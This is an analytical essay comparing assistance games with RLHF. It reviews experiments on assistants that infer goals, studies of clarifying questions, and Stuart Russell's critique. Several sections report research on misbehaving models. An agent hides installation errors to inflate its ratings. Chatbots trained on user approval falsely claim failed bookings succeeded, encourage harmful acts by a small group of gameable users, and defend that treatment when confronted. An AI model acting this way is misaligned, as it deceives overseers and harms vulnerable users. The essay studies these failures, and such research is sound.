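Laidlaw and colleagues also give an example of the behavior in a trained system. Their assistant helps a player build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft without being told what the house should look like. In one case the assistant built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. The player had not rated anything or given an instruction. The assistant had learned to infer the goal from ordinary moves in the game, such as breaking a block.

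RLHF can train this behavior away if evaluators rate replies one at a time. In the website example, a reply with a finished site is worth 4 on average, while one with the layout and a question is worth only 3, because the benefit of the answer arrives in a later reply. Training on these ratings would teach the assistant to guess. Laidlaw and colleagues point out more generally that training a model to produce single replies that people rate highly discourages it from asking clarifying questions or hedging.

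Developers can repair this without adopting assistance games. If evaluators rated the whole conversation, asking would earn 9 and guessing 4, so training would favor the question. The phases are also not strictly separate. RLHF fixes the network's weights before the conversation starts, but the network can still learn about the user's goal from the user's messages. A network may have learned to keep several interpretations of a request open and narrow them down as the conversation goes on, because replies produced that way scored well. It would then behave much like the player in an assistance game. Training doesn't guarantee this, since many networks could produce equally good replies to the training prompts and only some would reason this way.

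So the difference in form matters less than it first appears. But even if developers rate whole conversations, the two methods still maximize different things. The machine in an assistance game receives the person's actual reward, while a model trained with RLHF receives the evaluator's estimate of the reward earned.

### Evaluators who see only part of the work

Lang and colleagues studied what happens when those two rewards differ because the evaluator can't see everything. Evaluators often see only part of what an AI system did. A user who asks a chatbot to search the web usually sees the answer but not the pages it came from, and few people will read thousands of lines of a program's log before rating the result.

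In the paper's main example, an AI agent installs a driver for the graphics chip on someone's computer and then CUDA, which lets other programs use the chip for computation. The evaluator sees only a log. Installing the driver is worth 1 point. If CUDA then installs correctly, the total rises to 11, and if it fails, the total falls to −4. The agent can also add an instruction that suppresses error messages, and a failure hidden this way brings the total to −5.

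When the log mentions only the driver, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the error. If the evaluator considers these equally likely, it values the log at the average of 1 and −5, which is −2. A visible failure is valued at −4, so hiding errors improves the agent's ratings. The table gives each policy's value, calculated from Lang and colleagues' formulas, for this evaluator and for a more suspicious one.

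| Agent's policy | Real value (CUDA installs 50% of the time) | Value to an evaluator who suspects a hidden failure with probability 0.5 | Real value (CUDA installs 10% of the time) | Value to an evaluator who suspects a hidden failure with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install the driver and stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

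When CUDA installs half the time, the best policy is to attempt the installation and show any errors, but RLHF selects the policy that hides them because it appears to be worth 4.5. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. It occurs when a policy looks better to the evaluator than the best policy does and, on average, makes the evaluator overestimate the result by more. With these payoffs, RLHF stops favoring hidden errors only when the evaluator thinks there is more than a five in six chance that a silent log conceals a failure.

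The evaluator's suspicion causes a different problem when CUDA rarely installs. The agent should then stop after installing the driver, but a silent log looks to the evaluator like a concealed failure. RLHF therefore selects an agent that attempts the installation, usually fails, and shows the errors to prove that it is hiding nothing. This lowers the real value from 1 to −2.5. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, which they define as reducing how much the evaluator underestimates the result while lowering the real value.

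Lang and colleagues proved that, when the same events always produce the same log, if RLHF selects a policy that isn't the best and would reject the one that is, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that people's choices follow the formula for comparisons given above, which favors RLHF because real evaluators also make other mistakes. These failures would disappear if the evaluator knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, but Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic.

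They propose giving the learning algorithm a better model of the human evaluator, one that includes what the evaluator can see and what the evaluator believes about the rest. They tested this on four small cases with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy every time, while the corrected version found it in three cases, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the case with hidden errors and a 50% chance of success. There, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent has suppressed error messages, so comparing logs cannot show how much the evaluator cares about the difference.

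This repair counts against the idea that RLHF had already absorbed the framework. To fix RLHF, CHAI's researchers had to add an explicit account of how a person's behavior depends on what the person knows, which assistance games require and RLHF omits. Russell still treats the two as separate subjects. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, which he wrote with Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, studies a repeated game in which an assistant sees only the human's actions. It measures the assistant's performance against the best pair of policies the two players could have followed. This standard has no counterpart in RLHF, where the human does not act in the same environment as the assistant.

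Assistance games have a smaller advantage in practice than in theory, however. Laidlaw and colleagues say that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's payoff depends on the true reward and not on feedback. This does remove the incentive to win praise at the person's expense, but CHAI researchers studying observation interference found that an ideal assistant may still hide information when hiding it serves the person. Someone also has to supply the true reward during training. In the Minecraft experiments, the simulation specified which house the simulated player wanted to build. Developers don't have that information for real users with open-ended requests, so they must rely on what people say and do, the same kind of evidence RLHF uses.

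### Training on users' approval

Lang and colleagues studied agents in tiny decision problems with seven states. Micah Carroll and Anca Dragan of Berkeley were among those who looked for similar failures in language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been through safety training and behaved well almost everywhere. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, and the researchers used the ratings to update it so that highly rated replies became more likely.

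They used four settings with 128,000 different opening prompts between them.

| Setting | Simulated user | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence, and rewards support for it | Encourage the user and leave out the consequences |
| Booking | Wants a ticket and can't see that the booking tool has failed | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
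| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and enjoys it at first | Play down the dangers so that the user goes ahead |
| Politics | Reveals an opinion in the question | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds in these settings and grew more extreme as training continued. The booking result is almost the same deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues had described, except that a tool call failed instead of an installation.

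Every user in these runs gave ratings that rewarded bad behavior, which is unrealistic for therapy, since many people would value hard truths. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version in which only some users were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background descriptions. It encouraged them to harm themselves or others, and gave nearly everyone else proper advice. The descriptions portrayed the gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted when the researchers removed those traits from the descriptions.

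Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language mostly did not detect the change. After training, the chatbots often scored about the same as the original model, and in the version with 2% gameable users the differences vanished. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the training mix, improved the benchmark scores but did little to stop the harmful replies in the therapy setting. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot then learned to discourage users from booking at all, which is harder to notice.

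These results show what can happen, but not how often. The users were simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward the behavior they were looking for. They admit that their advice setting is unrealistic. The conversations lasted one or two turns, and attempts to train over as many as ten steps were too unstable to make the harm noticeably worse. The largest model they tested was Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, so the experiments provide little evidence about how today's much larger commercial models behave.

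Paid evaluators are also harder to exploit than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the person rating its reply and so can't adapt its tactics to that person's weaknesses. But evaluators can still be misled. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF taught language models to convince human evaluators that wrong answers to factual and programming questions were correct. That study used real people, which makes the simulated results more believable.

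The 2% experiment raises a problem for the view that learning about people is enough. The chatbot learned something about each user quickly, from indirect clues and without anyone telling it to, which is a skill a good assistant also needs. But it learned to predict which replies would get a thumbs-up, and for a small group of users this differed from what was good for them. RLHF can therefore absorb much of CHAI's method, including inferences about individuals, without the shared reward that was supposed to make those inferences safe.

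The harm came from optimizing a signal that people can be fooled into giving, which is Russell's complaint about recommenders that maximize clicks. It can't have come from treating an estimated reward function as certain, because Williams and colleagues' method trains directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, without a separate reward model. In this respect RLHF is still part of the standard model, in which developers choose what to measure and the machine maximizes the measurement.

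Russell's diagnosis has nevertheless influenced research on language models, where finding and patching bad incentives in rewards is a recognized line of work. These patches, like CHAI's sycophancy penalty, replace one fixed objective with another, so researchers have adopted his description of the problem more than his solution.

### Written standards and deference

OpenAI and Anthropic have also published standards for their models, which OpenAI calls a model spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. Lang and colleagues cite these documents as a reason for treating a company's many evaluators as one person with a fixed reward function, since people who judge replies by the same document should mostly agree. If so, the hidden goal that training recovers from the evaluators' judgments is the company's. This complicates the comparison with assistance games, in which the goal belongs to the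 person the machine is helping.

This difference may not be a defect. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also favored standards, but argued that the people affected should negotiate them. A standard may also require the model to work out what the user means. The model would then have a small assistance problem to solve in each conversation, within the company's limits. Developers would have absorbed the aim of assistance games, but they would be using a written rule to produce behavior that CHAI hoped would follow from the machine's uncertainty.

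This matters most for deference. A rule that a model should ask when a request is unclear, or stop when someone objects, is evidence that the company wants a deferential model. It is weaker evidence that training produces one, and no evidence that the model defers because it is unsure of its goal. If evaluators reward replies that accept correction, RLHF can teach a model to accept correction the same way it teaches politeness. That is closer to the hard-wired obedience in Carey's example than to the off-switch game. Deference trained this way could even be more robust, since it doesn't depend on the model having accurate beliefs about people.

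But good behavior that comes from training can also disappear with more training. Williams and colleagues began with a model that had learned to refuse harmful requests, and a few rounds of optimization for approval undid much of that. They also read the reasoning that a chatbot trained in the therapy setting wrote before it replied. The chatbot nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user and almost never reasoned its way back to better behavior. When they confronted it about treating users differently, it tended to end the conversation or to admit and defend the practice. These were informal observations of a single small model, and the reasoning a model writes may not be how it reached its reply. None of the experiments tested whether a model would let someone switch it off.

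Of the four claims, this one has the least evidence of absorption, because an obedient language model could look the same whether or not it was uncertain about its user's goals. To tell the two apart, researchers could give a model increasing evidence about what a user wants, keep its instructions about correction the same, and see whether it becomes less willing to stop when the user objects. If its deference comes from uncertainty, as in the off-switch game, its willingness to stop should fall as it becomes more confident, and fall faster with users who often make mistakes. If the model has only learned to obey, its confidence should make little difference.

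## The case that value learning was outcompeted

RLHF requires a language model that already writes passable answers and people to judge which of two answers is better. An assistance game requires a set of goals that people might have, a prediction of how a person with each goal would behave, and an algorithm that acts well without knowing which goal is right. Nobody had all three for realistic tasks when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Assistance games may therefore have lost for the practical reason that RLHF could improve a product immediately, rather than because anyone had disproved or absorbed them.

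### Two obstacles

Laidlaw and colleagues give two reasons why researchers had largely dismissed assistance games for complex tasks. One is the amount of computation needed to find a good policy. The machine has to track the probability of every possible goal and, before acting, consider how each thing the person might do next would change those probabilities. This is easy with ten possible goals, but a wall of 20 blocks, each made of one of ten materials, could be any of 10²⁰ walls, far too many to list, let alone plan for.

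The other problem is that an assistance game needs a model of human behavior. RLHF uses only a simple formula for how people choose between two answers. In an assistance game, the machine also has to predict what a person will do in response to its actions, and an assistant trained with an inaccurate model of people may work badly with real ones. Earlier experiments mostly avoided both problems by staying small. They had around ten possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones on a small grid, and their simulated people often behaved quite unlike real ones.

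### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

Laidlaw and colleagues set out to solve a much larger game, in which a human and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each empty or holding one of nine kinds of block. Either player can move, place a block, break one or do nothing, which makes more than 20,000 possible actions, although most are unavailable at any given moment. Only the human sees the plan of the house, and the players can't send messages, so the assistant has to work out the plan from what the human builds.

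The plans come from houses that people built in an earlier study, and the researchers held some back for testing. About 10⁴⁰⁰ plans are possible, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier work. Both players gain a point when either moves the structure one step closer to the plan, and lose a point when either moves it one step further away. Some help requires little knowledge of the plan. For example, the assistant can dig out the foundation once the human has marked its outline. But adding decorations requires knowing exactly what the human wants.

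The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm often used for RLHF. They paired the assistant with a simulated human and let it learn by trial and error which actions increased the shared reward. The assistant could easily build a house when given the plan, but it gave no help when the plan was hidden.

The reward gave the assistant too little guidance. Much of it depended on what the human did, and even a sensible guess about the plan sometimes lost a point. Early in training, the assistant's attempts to place or break blocks were usually mistakes. Suppose that 40% of the blocks it places are right and earn a point each, while the rest lose a point each. Each block then loses 0.2 points on average, so the assistant does better to stop building, and once it stops, it never gets good enough at guessing the plan to earn points by building. Rewarding the assistant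 only for its own actions, and giving it extra encouragement for placing the correct kind of block, helped slightly. But an assistant rewarded only for its own actions is no longer playing an assistance game, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that it could have a reason to stop the human from building so that it can do the work itself.

### Separating prediction from action

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the plan separately from learning how to act. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with tree search, which tries out possible sequences of moves before choosing one. In chess, the rules determine what each move leads to. In the building game, the next state depends on what the human does, and the reward depends on a plan the assistant can't see. AssistanceZero therefore uses a network with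 four outputs, or heads:

- a policy head, which suggests promising actions;
- a value head, which estimates how much reward is still to come;
- a reward head, which gives the probability of each kind of block at each location in the plan;
- a human-action head, which predicts what the human will do next.

The search uses the last two heads to fill in what the assistant can't observe. Suppose the network gives an empty location a 70% chance of needing stone, a 20% chance of needing wood and a 10% chance of staying empty. Placing stone there earns 1 point if stone is correct, 0 if wood is correct and −1 if the location should be empty, so the search values the move at 0.6. Storing a separate guess for each location avoids having to list 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. During training, the researchers give the true plan to the learning algorithm so that the reward head can improve.

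They tested each assistant on 1,000 houses it had not seen in training, with the simulated human it had trained with. The table gives the averages.

| Assistant | House completed | Human-model actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated human about a fifth of the work and finished more of the house. It did equally well when the researchers turned off search during testing, so its advantage came from training rather than extra computation. A version without memory of past actions built essentially nothing, as one would expect if the assistant helps by inferring the plan from the human's earlier actions.

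The comparison did not give both assistants the same amount of computation. Based on the settings Laidlaw and colleagues report, the PPO assistant trained on about 4.9 million steps of play, while AssistanceZero trained on about 8.2 million and simulated 100 continuations before each action. More training alone is unlikely to have fixed the PPO assistant, which had learned to do almost nothing, but the experiment doesn't show how large the gap would be with equal computation.

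### Choosing a model of people

A fixed simulated human does not remove the second obstacle, because real people might behave differently. The researchers recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, nine of them with an experienced player as assistant, and used the recordings to compare eight models of human behavior. Two were based on the assumption that people act almost optimally. Three imitated the recorded actions, and three combined imitation with planning by searching for actions that were both useful and typical of people. The table shows four of the eight. Prediction error measures how badly a model predicted the actions of real people building alone.

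| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Near-optimal (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The near-optimal models built much faster than people and predicted their actions poorly. The imitators predicted individual actions well, but their small errors accumulated, so they fell far behind. Models that combined imitation with planning predicted actions nearly as well and built at close to the speed of people. The researchers also trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the other models. Assistants trained with the near-optimal models did worst, and those trained with the combined models generally did best.

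This result matters for inverse reinforcement learning, which often assumes that people act almost optimally. It supports the old worry that a poor model of humans makes an assistant perform badly. It also shows that, in a simple setting, a few hours of recordings and a good algorithm can produce an adequate model.

### Tests against imitation and with real people

The researchers then compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained in a way similar to the first stages of language-model training. They pretrained a network to predict building actions from 10,000 simulated sessions in which the plan was hidden, then fine-tuned it to imitate the expert human assistant, trying 540 combinations of settings. The simulated human took 245 actions alone, 241 with the fine-tuned assistant, and 179 with AssistanceZero. The fine-tuned assistant built about 3% of the house, and AssistanceZero built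 26%.

Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with the human expert, in random order. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the helpfulness of the fine-tuned assistant at 1.7, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the expert at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Because both the participants and the houses were new to the assistant, this is the best evidence that the human model was good enough for its purpose.

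But the experiment included no RLHF assistant, so it does not show that assistance games beat RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF for language models usually compares single replies. The equivalent here would be single actions, more than half of which are just movements, and it is hard to judge whether a step to the left was more helpful than a step up. That is a good reason not to compare single actions, but raters could have compared recordings of longer stretches of play, much as they did in Christiano's original version of RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues add that SFT alone often brings language models close to the performance of RLHF. But the imitation assistant in this experiment was a weak baseline. It had only nine sessions of expert help to learn from and was never trained with a reward, while AssistanceZero trained for millions of steps and was scored against the true plan.

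The building game also leaves out much of what makes people hard to help. Each participant received a finished plan that was displayed block by block and never changed. Participants didn't have to decide what they wanted and couldn't be flattered or misled into wanting something else. The results counter the claim that large assistance games are impossible to solve, but whether solving them produces a better general assistant than RLHF remains open.

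### A guarantee, ten years later

AssistanceZero works in practice but has no theoretical guarantee of performance. In July 2026, ten years after the original CIRL paper, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues published learning algorithms for assistance games that they describe as the first to be both efficient and backed by a proof of performance. They study many short rounds instead of one long task. In each round, the human learns a new preference θ and acts. The assistant sees the action but not θ and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The assistant learns the reward only for the response it gave.

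The two players, a human and an assistant, have to develop a shared code as they go, because the human's actions both earn reward and signal what the human wants. Checking every possible code to find the best one is impractical. With ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, the human and the assistant each have 10¹⁰ policies, which makes 10²⁰ pairs.

Even clever methods can miss the best plan, as a small example shows. Suppose a person wants one of six dishes, each equally likely, and can press only one of two buttons. The assistant can then bring one of three baskets, containing dishes 1–3, dishes 4–6 or dishes 2–5. The best plan assigns one button to dishes 1–3 and the other to dishes 4–6, which covers all six. A greedy planner starts with the largest basket, 2–5, and can then add only one more dish, so it covers five.

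With k buttons, each greedy choice closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best possible result. After k choices, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the gap remains, which is a quarter for two buttons and approaches 1/e, about 0.37, as k grows. The greedy planner therefore always gets at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best result. Guaranteeing a larger fraction for every problem of this kind is NP-hard, so almost nobody expects an efficient method to exist. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that an assistance game can encode any such problem, so it has the same limit.

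Their algorithms reach that limit. They exploit the same diminishing returns as the greedy planner, since each response added to the assistant's repertoire helps less when the repertoire is already large. They measure performance by regret:

regret = (1 − 1/e) × reward of the best fixed pair of policies − reward earned.

After T rounds, regret grows no faster than about T^(3/4), or √T if the players agree on a code beforehand. After 10,000 rounds, the average shortfall per round is about 0.1 without a code and 0.01 with one, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. With enough rounds, the players therefore earn on average at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair would have earned.

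The proof assumes that the preferences, which can vary from round to round, are all fixed in advance and don't respond to what the players do. Without this assumption, the guarantee fails. Suppose there are three preferences and two signals. A fixed pair of policies can handle the two most common preferences and so succeed in at least two thirds of the rounds. But an opponent who has watched the players learn can pick, each round, a preference that they will communicate correctly at most half the time, because two signals can't reliably stand for three preferences. The players then average at least a sixth of a point per round less than the fixed pair, however long they practice.

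The assumption excludes cases where a machine changes what people want, which was Russell's worry about recommender systems. Real preferences don't change adversarially, so a useful guarantee might still be possible under milder influence, but nobody has proved one.

Two other conditions are just as hard to meet in practice. The assistant must see the true reward after every round, whereas a real assistant usually sees only a person's reaction. The human must also follow a prescribed learning algorithm that changes strategy rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. This avoids the problem of modeling people by assuming they behave as the theory requires.

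The 63% limit explains part of the competitive disadvantage of assistance games, but like the earlier criticisms, it doesn't show that the framework is mistaken. The limit describes the worst case, and many practical problems that are intractable in the worst case are manageable in the cases people care about. It also applies to any method for achieving the best possible cooperation between a person and a machine under these conditions. RLHF avoids it by training for an easier goal, a model that raters like.

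### Replacing RLHF in language models

At the end of their paper, Laidlaw and colleagues outline how developers could use an assistance game to post-train a language model. The actions would be chat messages, and the hidden goals would be descriptions of tasks that people might want done. A second language model, prompted with one of these tasks and perhaps fine-tuned on real conversations, would play the user. A third model, given the task description, would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming tasks, hidden tests could replace the judge.

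An assistant trained this way would have an incentive to ask questions, because it would be rewarded at the end of the conversation. It would gain less by fooling the simulated user, because the judge would score it against what the user really wanted. The judge could still make mistakes, so some incentive to deceive would remain.

The closest published test comes from a Berkeley team that includes Serina Chang, one of CHAI's newest faculty members. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as an assistant through conversations of up to five turns with a simulated user. The simulated user and the judges knew the user's goal, but the assistant did not. The team changed only the simulated user between experiments, so the results show how much the model of the human matters.

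In one version, an ordinary chat model played the user by following written instructions. In another, the researchers fine-tuned the user model on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. They then had 283 people talk to the resulting assistants and choose between them.

| Comparison | Win rate with real people |
|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing user, against untrained assistant | 50.6% ± 4.2 |
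| Trained with fine-tuned user, against untrained assistant | 58.1% ± 3.8 |
| Trained with fine-tuned user, against trained with role-playing user | 57.3% ± 3.8 |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score in simulation but made no detectable difference to real people. The role-player was too predictable to teach the assistant how to handle real users, who rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. Giving the role-player a personality trait such as impatience helped on an automated benchmark, but not enough to close the gap. Using a larger role-playing model brought no clear gain, but enlarging the fine-tuned user model from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the trained assistant's win rate over the untrained one on that benchmark from 68% to 75%.

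The gains were largest for creative writing, role-playing and editing, and were not significant for mathematics or programming. This fits the idea that the assistant got better at working out what people want but not at solving problems. But the baseline was an ordinary instruction-tuned model, and the table includes no comparison with RLHF given the same amount of additional training. The assistant had only 3 billion parameters, so its improvement may not carry over to much larger models that already handle conversations well.

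*Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) had found a related problem with tests in which chat models play users. These simulated users are too cooperative, which makes the assistants being tested look better than they are. The paper's remedy was also a model trained specifically to behave like a user.

By October 2026, other researchers were working on parts of the same approach. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), researchers withheld parts of a complete request, trained assistants to ask for them within a limited number of turns, and measured both the quality of the result and the burden on real users. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports better assistants, with much less computation, when the reward comes directly from the simulated user instead of a separate judge. Removing the judge may make assistants less safe,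 because Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a separate judge so that an assistant could not earn its reward by fooling the user.

### Reasoning about questions without more training

Developers can also apply an assistance game to a finished language model without training it further. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, define a "conversational assistance game" in which the hidden θ is a description of the user's intention in ordinary language. They write that existing algorithms for assistance games, including AssistanceZero, can't handle goals and actions of this kind. Their method, REVOIR, has a language model do the work in four steps:

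1. It proposes several interpretations of the request and scores how well each fits the conversation.
2. It imagines how the user would answer a possible question under each interpretation.
3. It estimates how much better its next action would be after hearing the answer.
4. It asks the question only if the expected improvement is worth more than the user's time.

The method also allows for a user who may correct a mistake without being asked. In the earlier website example, the finished site was worth 10 points and asking first subtracted 1, leaving 9. If correcting a wrong guess also subtracts 1 point and rebuilding subtracts nothing, a guess that is wrong half the time is worth 9.5 on average, so guessing is better than asking. If a wrong guess does lasting damage, asking is better again.

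The researchers tested REVOIR on household cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. Given some examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56–59% of the hidden preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also scored about 6 points higher than an assistant that always asked. On ambiguous factual questions, it asked less when users could correct its answers, while the other methods asked more. Ordinary reasoning models mostly used extra thinking time to improve their answers, so they asked fewer questions.

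These results are good evidence that the framework can still improve language models trained in other ways. But the users were simulated, and in the cooking tasks REVOIR had to ask all its questions before starting work. It also looks only one question ahead. Tan Zhi-Xuan, who co-wrote the REVOIR paper, had argued in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* against treating preferences as the whole of what people value, but evidently still finds assistance games useful.

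### Helping without knowing the goal

A group that included Dragan avoided inferring goals altogether. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes training assistants to increase a person's empowerment, roughly how much the person's next choices affect what happens later. When programmers type routine code, their next words are easy to predict and have little effect on what follows. An assistant that fills in the routine part and then stops leaves the programmer at a point where the choice matters.

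The training method teaches the assistant to write only predictable text. A language model reads an unfinished program and calculates the probability of each piece of the text that follows. The researchers train the assistant on the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold. If the next three pieces have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4, the running products are 0.95, 0.86 and 0.34. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write the first two pieces and leave the third to the programmer.

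Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and one without this training whose suggestions stopped after 20 tokens. Fourteen (78%) said they would rather use the empowering assistant. It made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, but people accepted a larger share of them, 8.1% compared with 6.2%, and deleted less of what they had accepted. In a simulation with another language model as the programmer, the method raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline.

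Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as a special case of the assistance game, in which the person's influence over the future stands in for the unknown reward. This keeps the idea of helping another agent but gives up value learning, since the assistant never tries to find out what the person wants. Training therefore needs only existing text and no ratings. But the assistant can do less, because someone who wants a whole task finished needs an assistant that knows the goal. The method succeeded in tests, but these covered only competition-style programming problems and included no assistant trained with RLHF, the usual method, so they don't show that empowerment would beat it.

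### How much interest there is

These projects amount to a modest revival. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) gave a spotlight talk on their building-game paper, *Scalably Solving Assistance Games*, at a workshop on how humans and AI change each other, and presented the full paper at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. Shallow Review's entry on assistance games lists only five recent outputs, four of them co-written by Russell or Dragan. REVOIR came from Singapore and Oxford, so interest has spread beyond Berkeley and its graduates. The field is still small enough that a few people could change its direction.

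Training with simulated users is a much larger field. Suh and colleagues cite many projects that train assistants this way, and researchers can do such work without thinking of it as an assistance game. If companies adopt the method that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed, they may get it from this literature. It would then be debatable whether the assistance-game framework had succeeded or engineers had reinvented its useful parts.

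### Would a better method have won anyway?

A skeptic can object that "outcompeted" is too kind to value learning. AI companies have enormous budgets and employ several of the people who developed assistance games. The companies would have made money from a method that produced clearly better assistants, so on this view, the fact that they didn't switch to assistance games suggests that the method wasn't better.

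This describes the years up to 2022 fairly well. Someone who has to ship a product is better off with a method that runs than with one nobody can compute. CHAI also had six years before ChatGPT to scale up assistance games, with the field's attention and a growing budget, and its algorithms still handled only small problems. The difficulty was therefore partly due to the method itself, not only to RLHF drawing people away.

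The objection is weaker as a prediction, because language models displaced assistance games but also removed much of what had held them back. An assistance game for conversation needs a simulated person who writes like a real one and a way to judge whether a task is done. Neither existed in usable form in 2016, and language models now provide both. This could explain why nearly all the serious trials date from 2025 and 2026.

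The experiment by Suh and colleagues also shows how a reasonable company could have wrongly dismissed the framework. A team that tried the recipe with a role-playing user would have seen no improvement with real people and might well have dropped it. But the assistant improved when the simulated user was better and everything else stayed the same, so the fault would have been in the human model. One failed trial, or several, can't show that the framework has nothing to offer when its results depend so heavily on a component that is still getting better.

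Companies may also have little reason to pay for the main advantage CHAI claims. Users notice when an assistant gives a good answer immediately, and a clarifying question can feel like a delay. They are much less likely to notice when an assistant hides a failure from them, so preventing this might not increase sales. Commercial success is therefore a poor test of safety, even though it is a fair test of usefulness. However, users do notice when an assistant confidently does the wrong task, which gives companies some commercial reason to solve the problems that assistance games address.

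The public record doesn't show how far companies have gone with assistance games, because they rarely publish full details of their training. One of them may have tested something close to an assistance game and rejected it, or may be using one. For the period up to ChatGPT, being outcompeted explains the framework's decline better than being refuted or absorbed. For the years since, the evidence shows only that nobody has published a fair comparison between assistance games and competing methods.

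### What a fair comparison would need

A comparison of assistance games with standard RLHF would have to separate three changes that usually come together. In an assistance game, the reward covers the whole conversation, the judge sees the user's hidden goal, and the assistant may explicitly track what that goal might be. If the assistance game won, any of these changes could be the reason. Training four versions of the same starting model would make it possible to tell which changes mattered.

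| Version | What training rewards | What the judge knows | Explicit beliefs about the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | Single reply | The conversation | No |
| RLHF on conversations | Whole conversation | The conversation | No |
| Assistance game, simple | Whole conversation | The conversation and the hidden goal | No |
| Assistance game with planning | Whole conversation | The conversation and the hidden goal | Yes |

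Each version should get the same total amount of computation, including any used to simulate users, judge conversations and search ahead. Otherwise an assistance game could win just by using more computation. Human effort needs a budget too, because rating answers and recording conversations both cost money, and a method that needs less of one may need more of the other. The test should cover several budgets, since RLHF might be ahead when computation is scarce but fall behind when there is plenty.

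Real people should then bring their own tasks, including some they can't fully describe at the start. Their ratings alone would favor whatever is best at pleasing them, so the researchers would also need to check the results in ways the assistant can't influence, such as running hidden tests on its code or asking users a week later whether the work was good. Some tasks should include failures the user can't see, because that is where RLHF is most likely to reward concealment.

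The number of participants would matter too. Suh and colleagues measured win rates to within about 4 percentage points with 283 people, and halving that margin would take roughly four times as many comparisons. A large AI company could easily run a study of this size, and a university group could run a smaller version with an open model.

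## Russell's view that language models took the wrong road

Russell agrees that language models displaced assistance games but doesn't think this makes the models a good choice. In a 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he imagined an aviation industry that lost interest in engines and bred ever larger birds. The birds grew big enough to carry passengers and attracted most of the investment. When the regulator asked for evidence of safety, the birds were still eating passengers or dropping them in the ocean, so the breeders lobbied Congress to abolish the rules.

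Russell's view combines several claims that need separate evidence. He thinks that training on human writing gives machines human goals, and that nobody can give strong assurances about machines built this way. He has also doubted that language models can lead to human-level intelligence.

### Goals copied from people

Russell says that until about 2020, AI researchers tried to build machines that choose actions likely to achieve an objective. Then, he said at a conference in November 2026, they "started just imitating human beings". Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* reports his argument that the people who wrote the training data want to stay alive, get rich, find a spouse and gain power, so a machine that imitates them will probably have the same objectives. In the 2024 talk, he reasoned that because people with goals produced the data, the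 simplest model that reproduces it is likely to contain goals too. His example was chatbots that try to persuade users to marry them.

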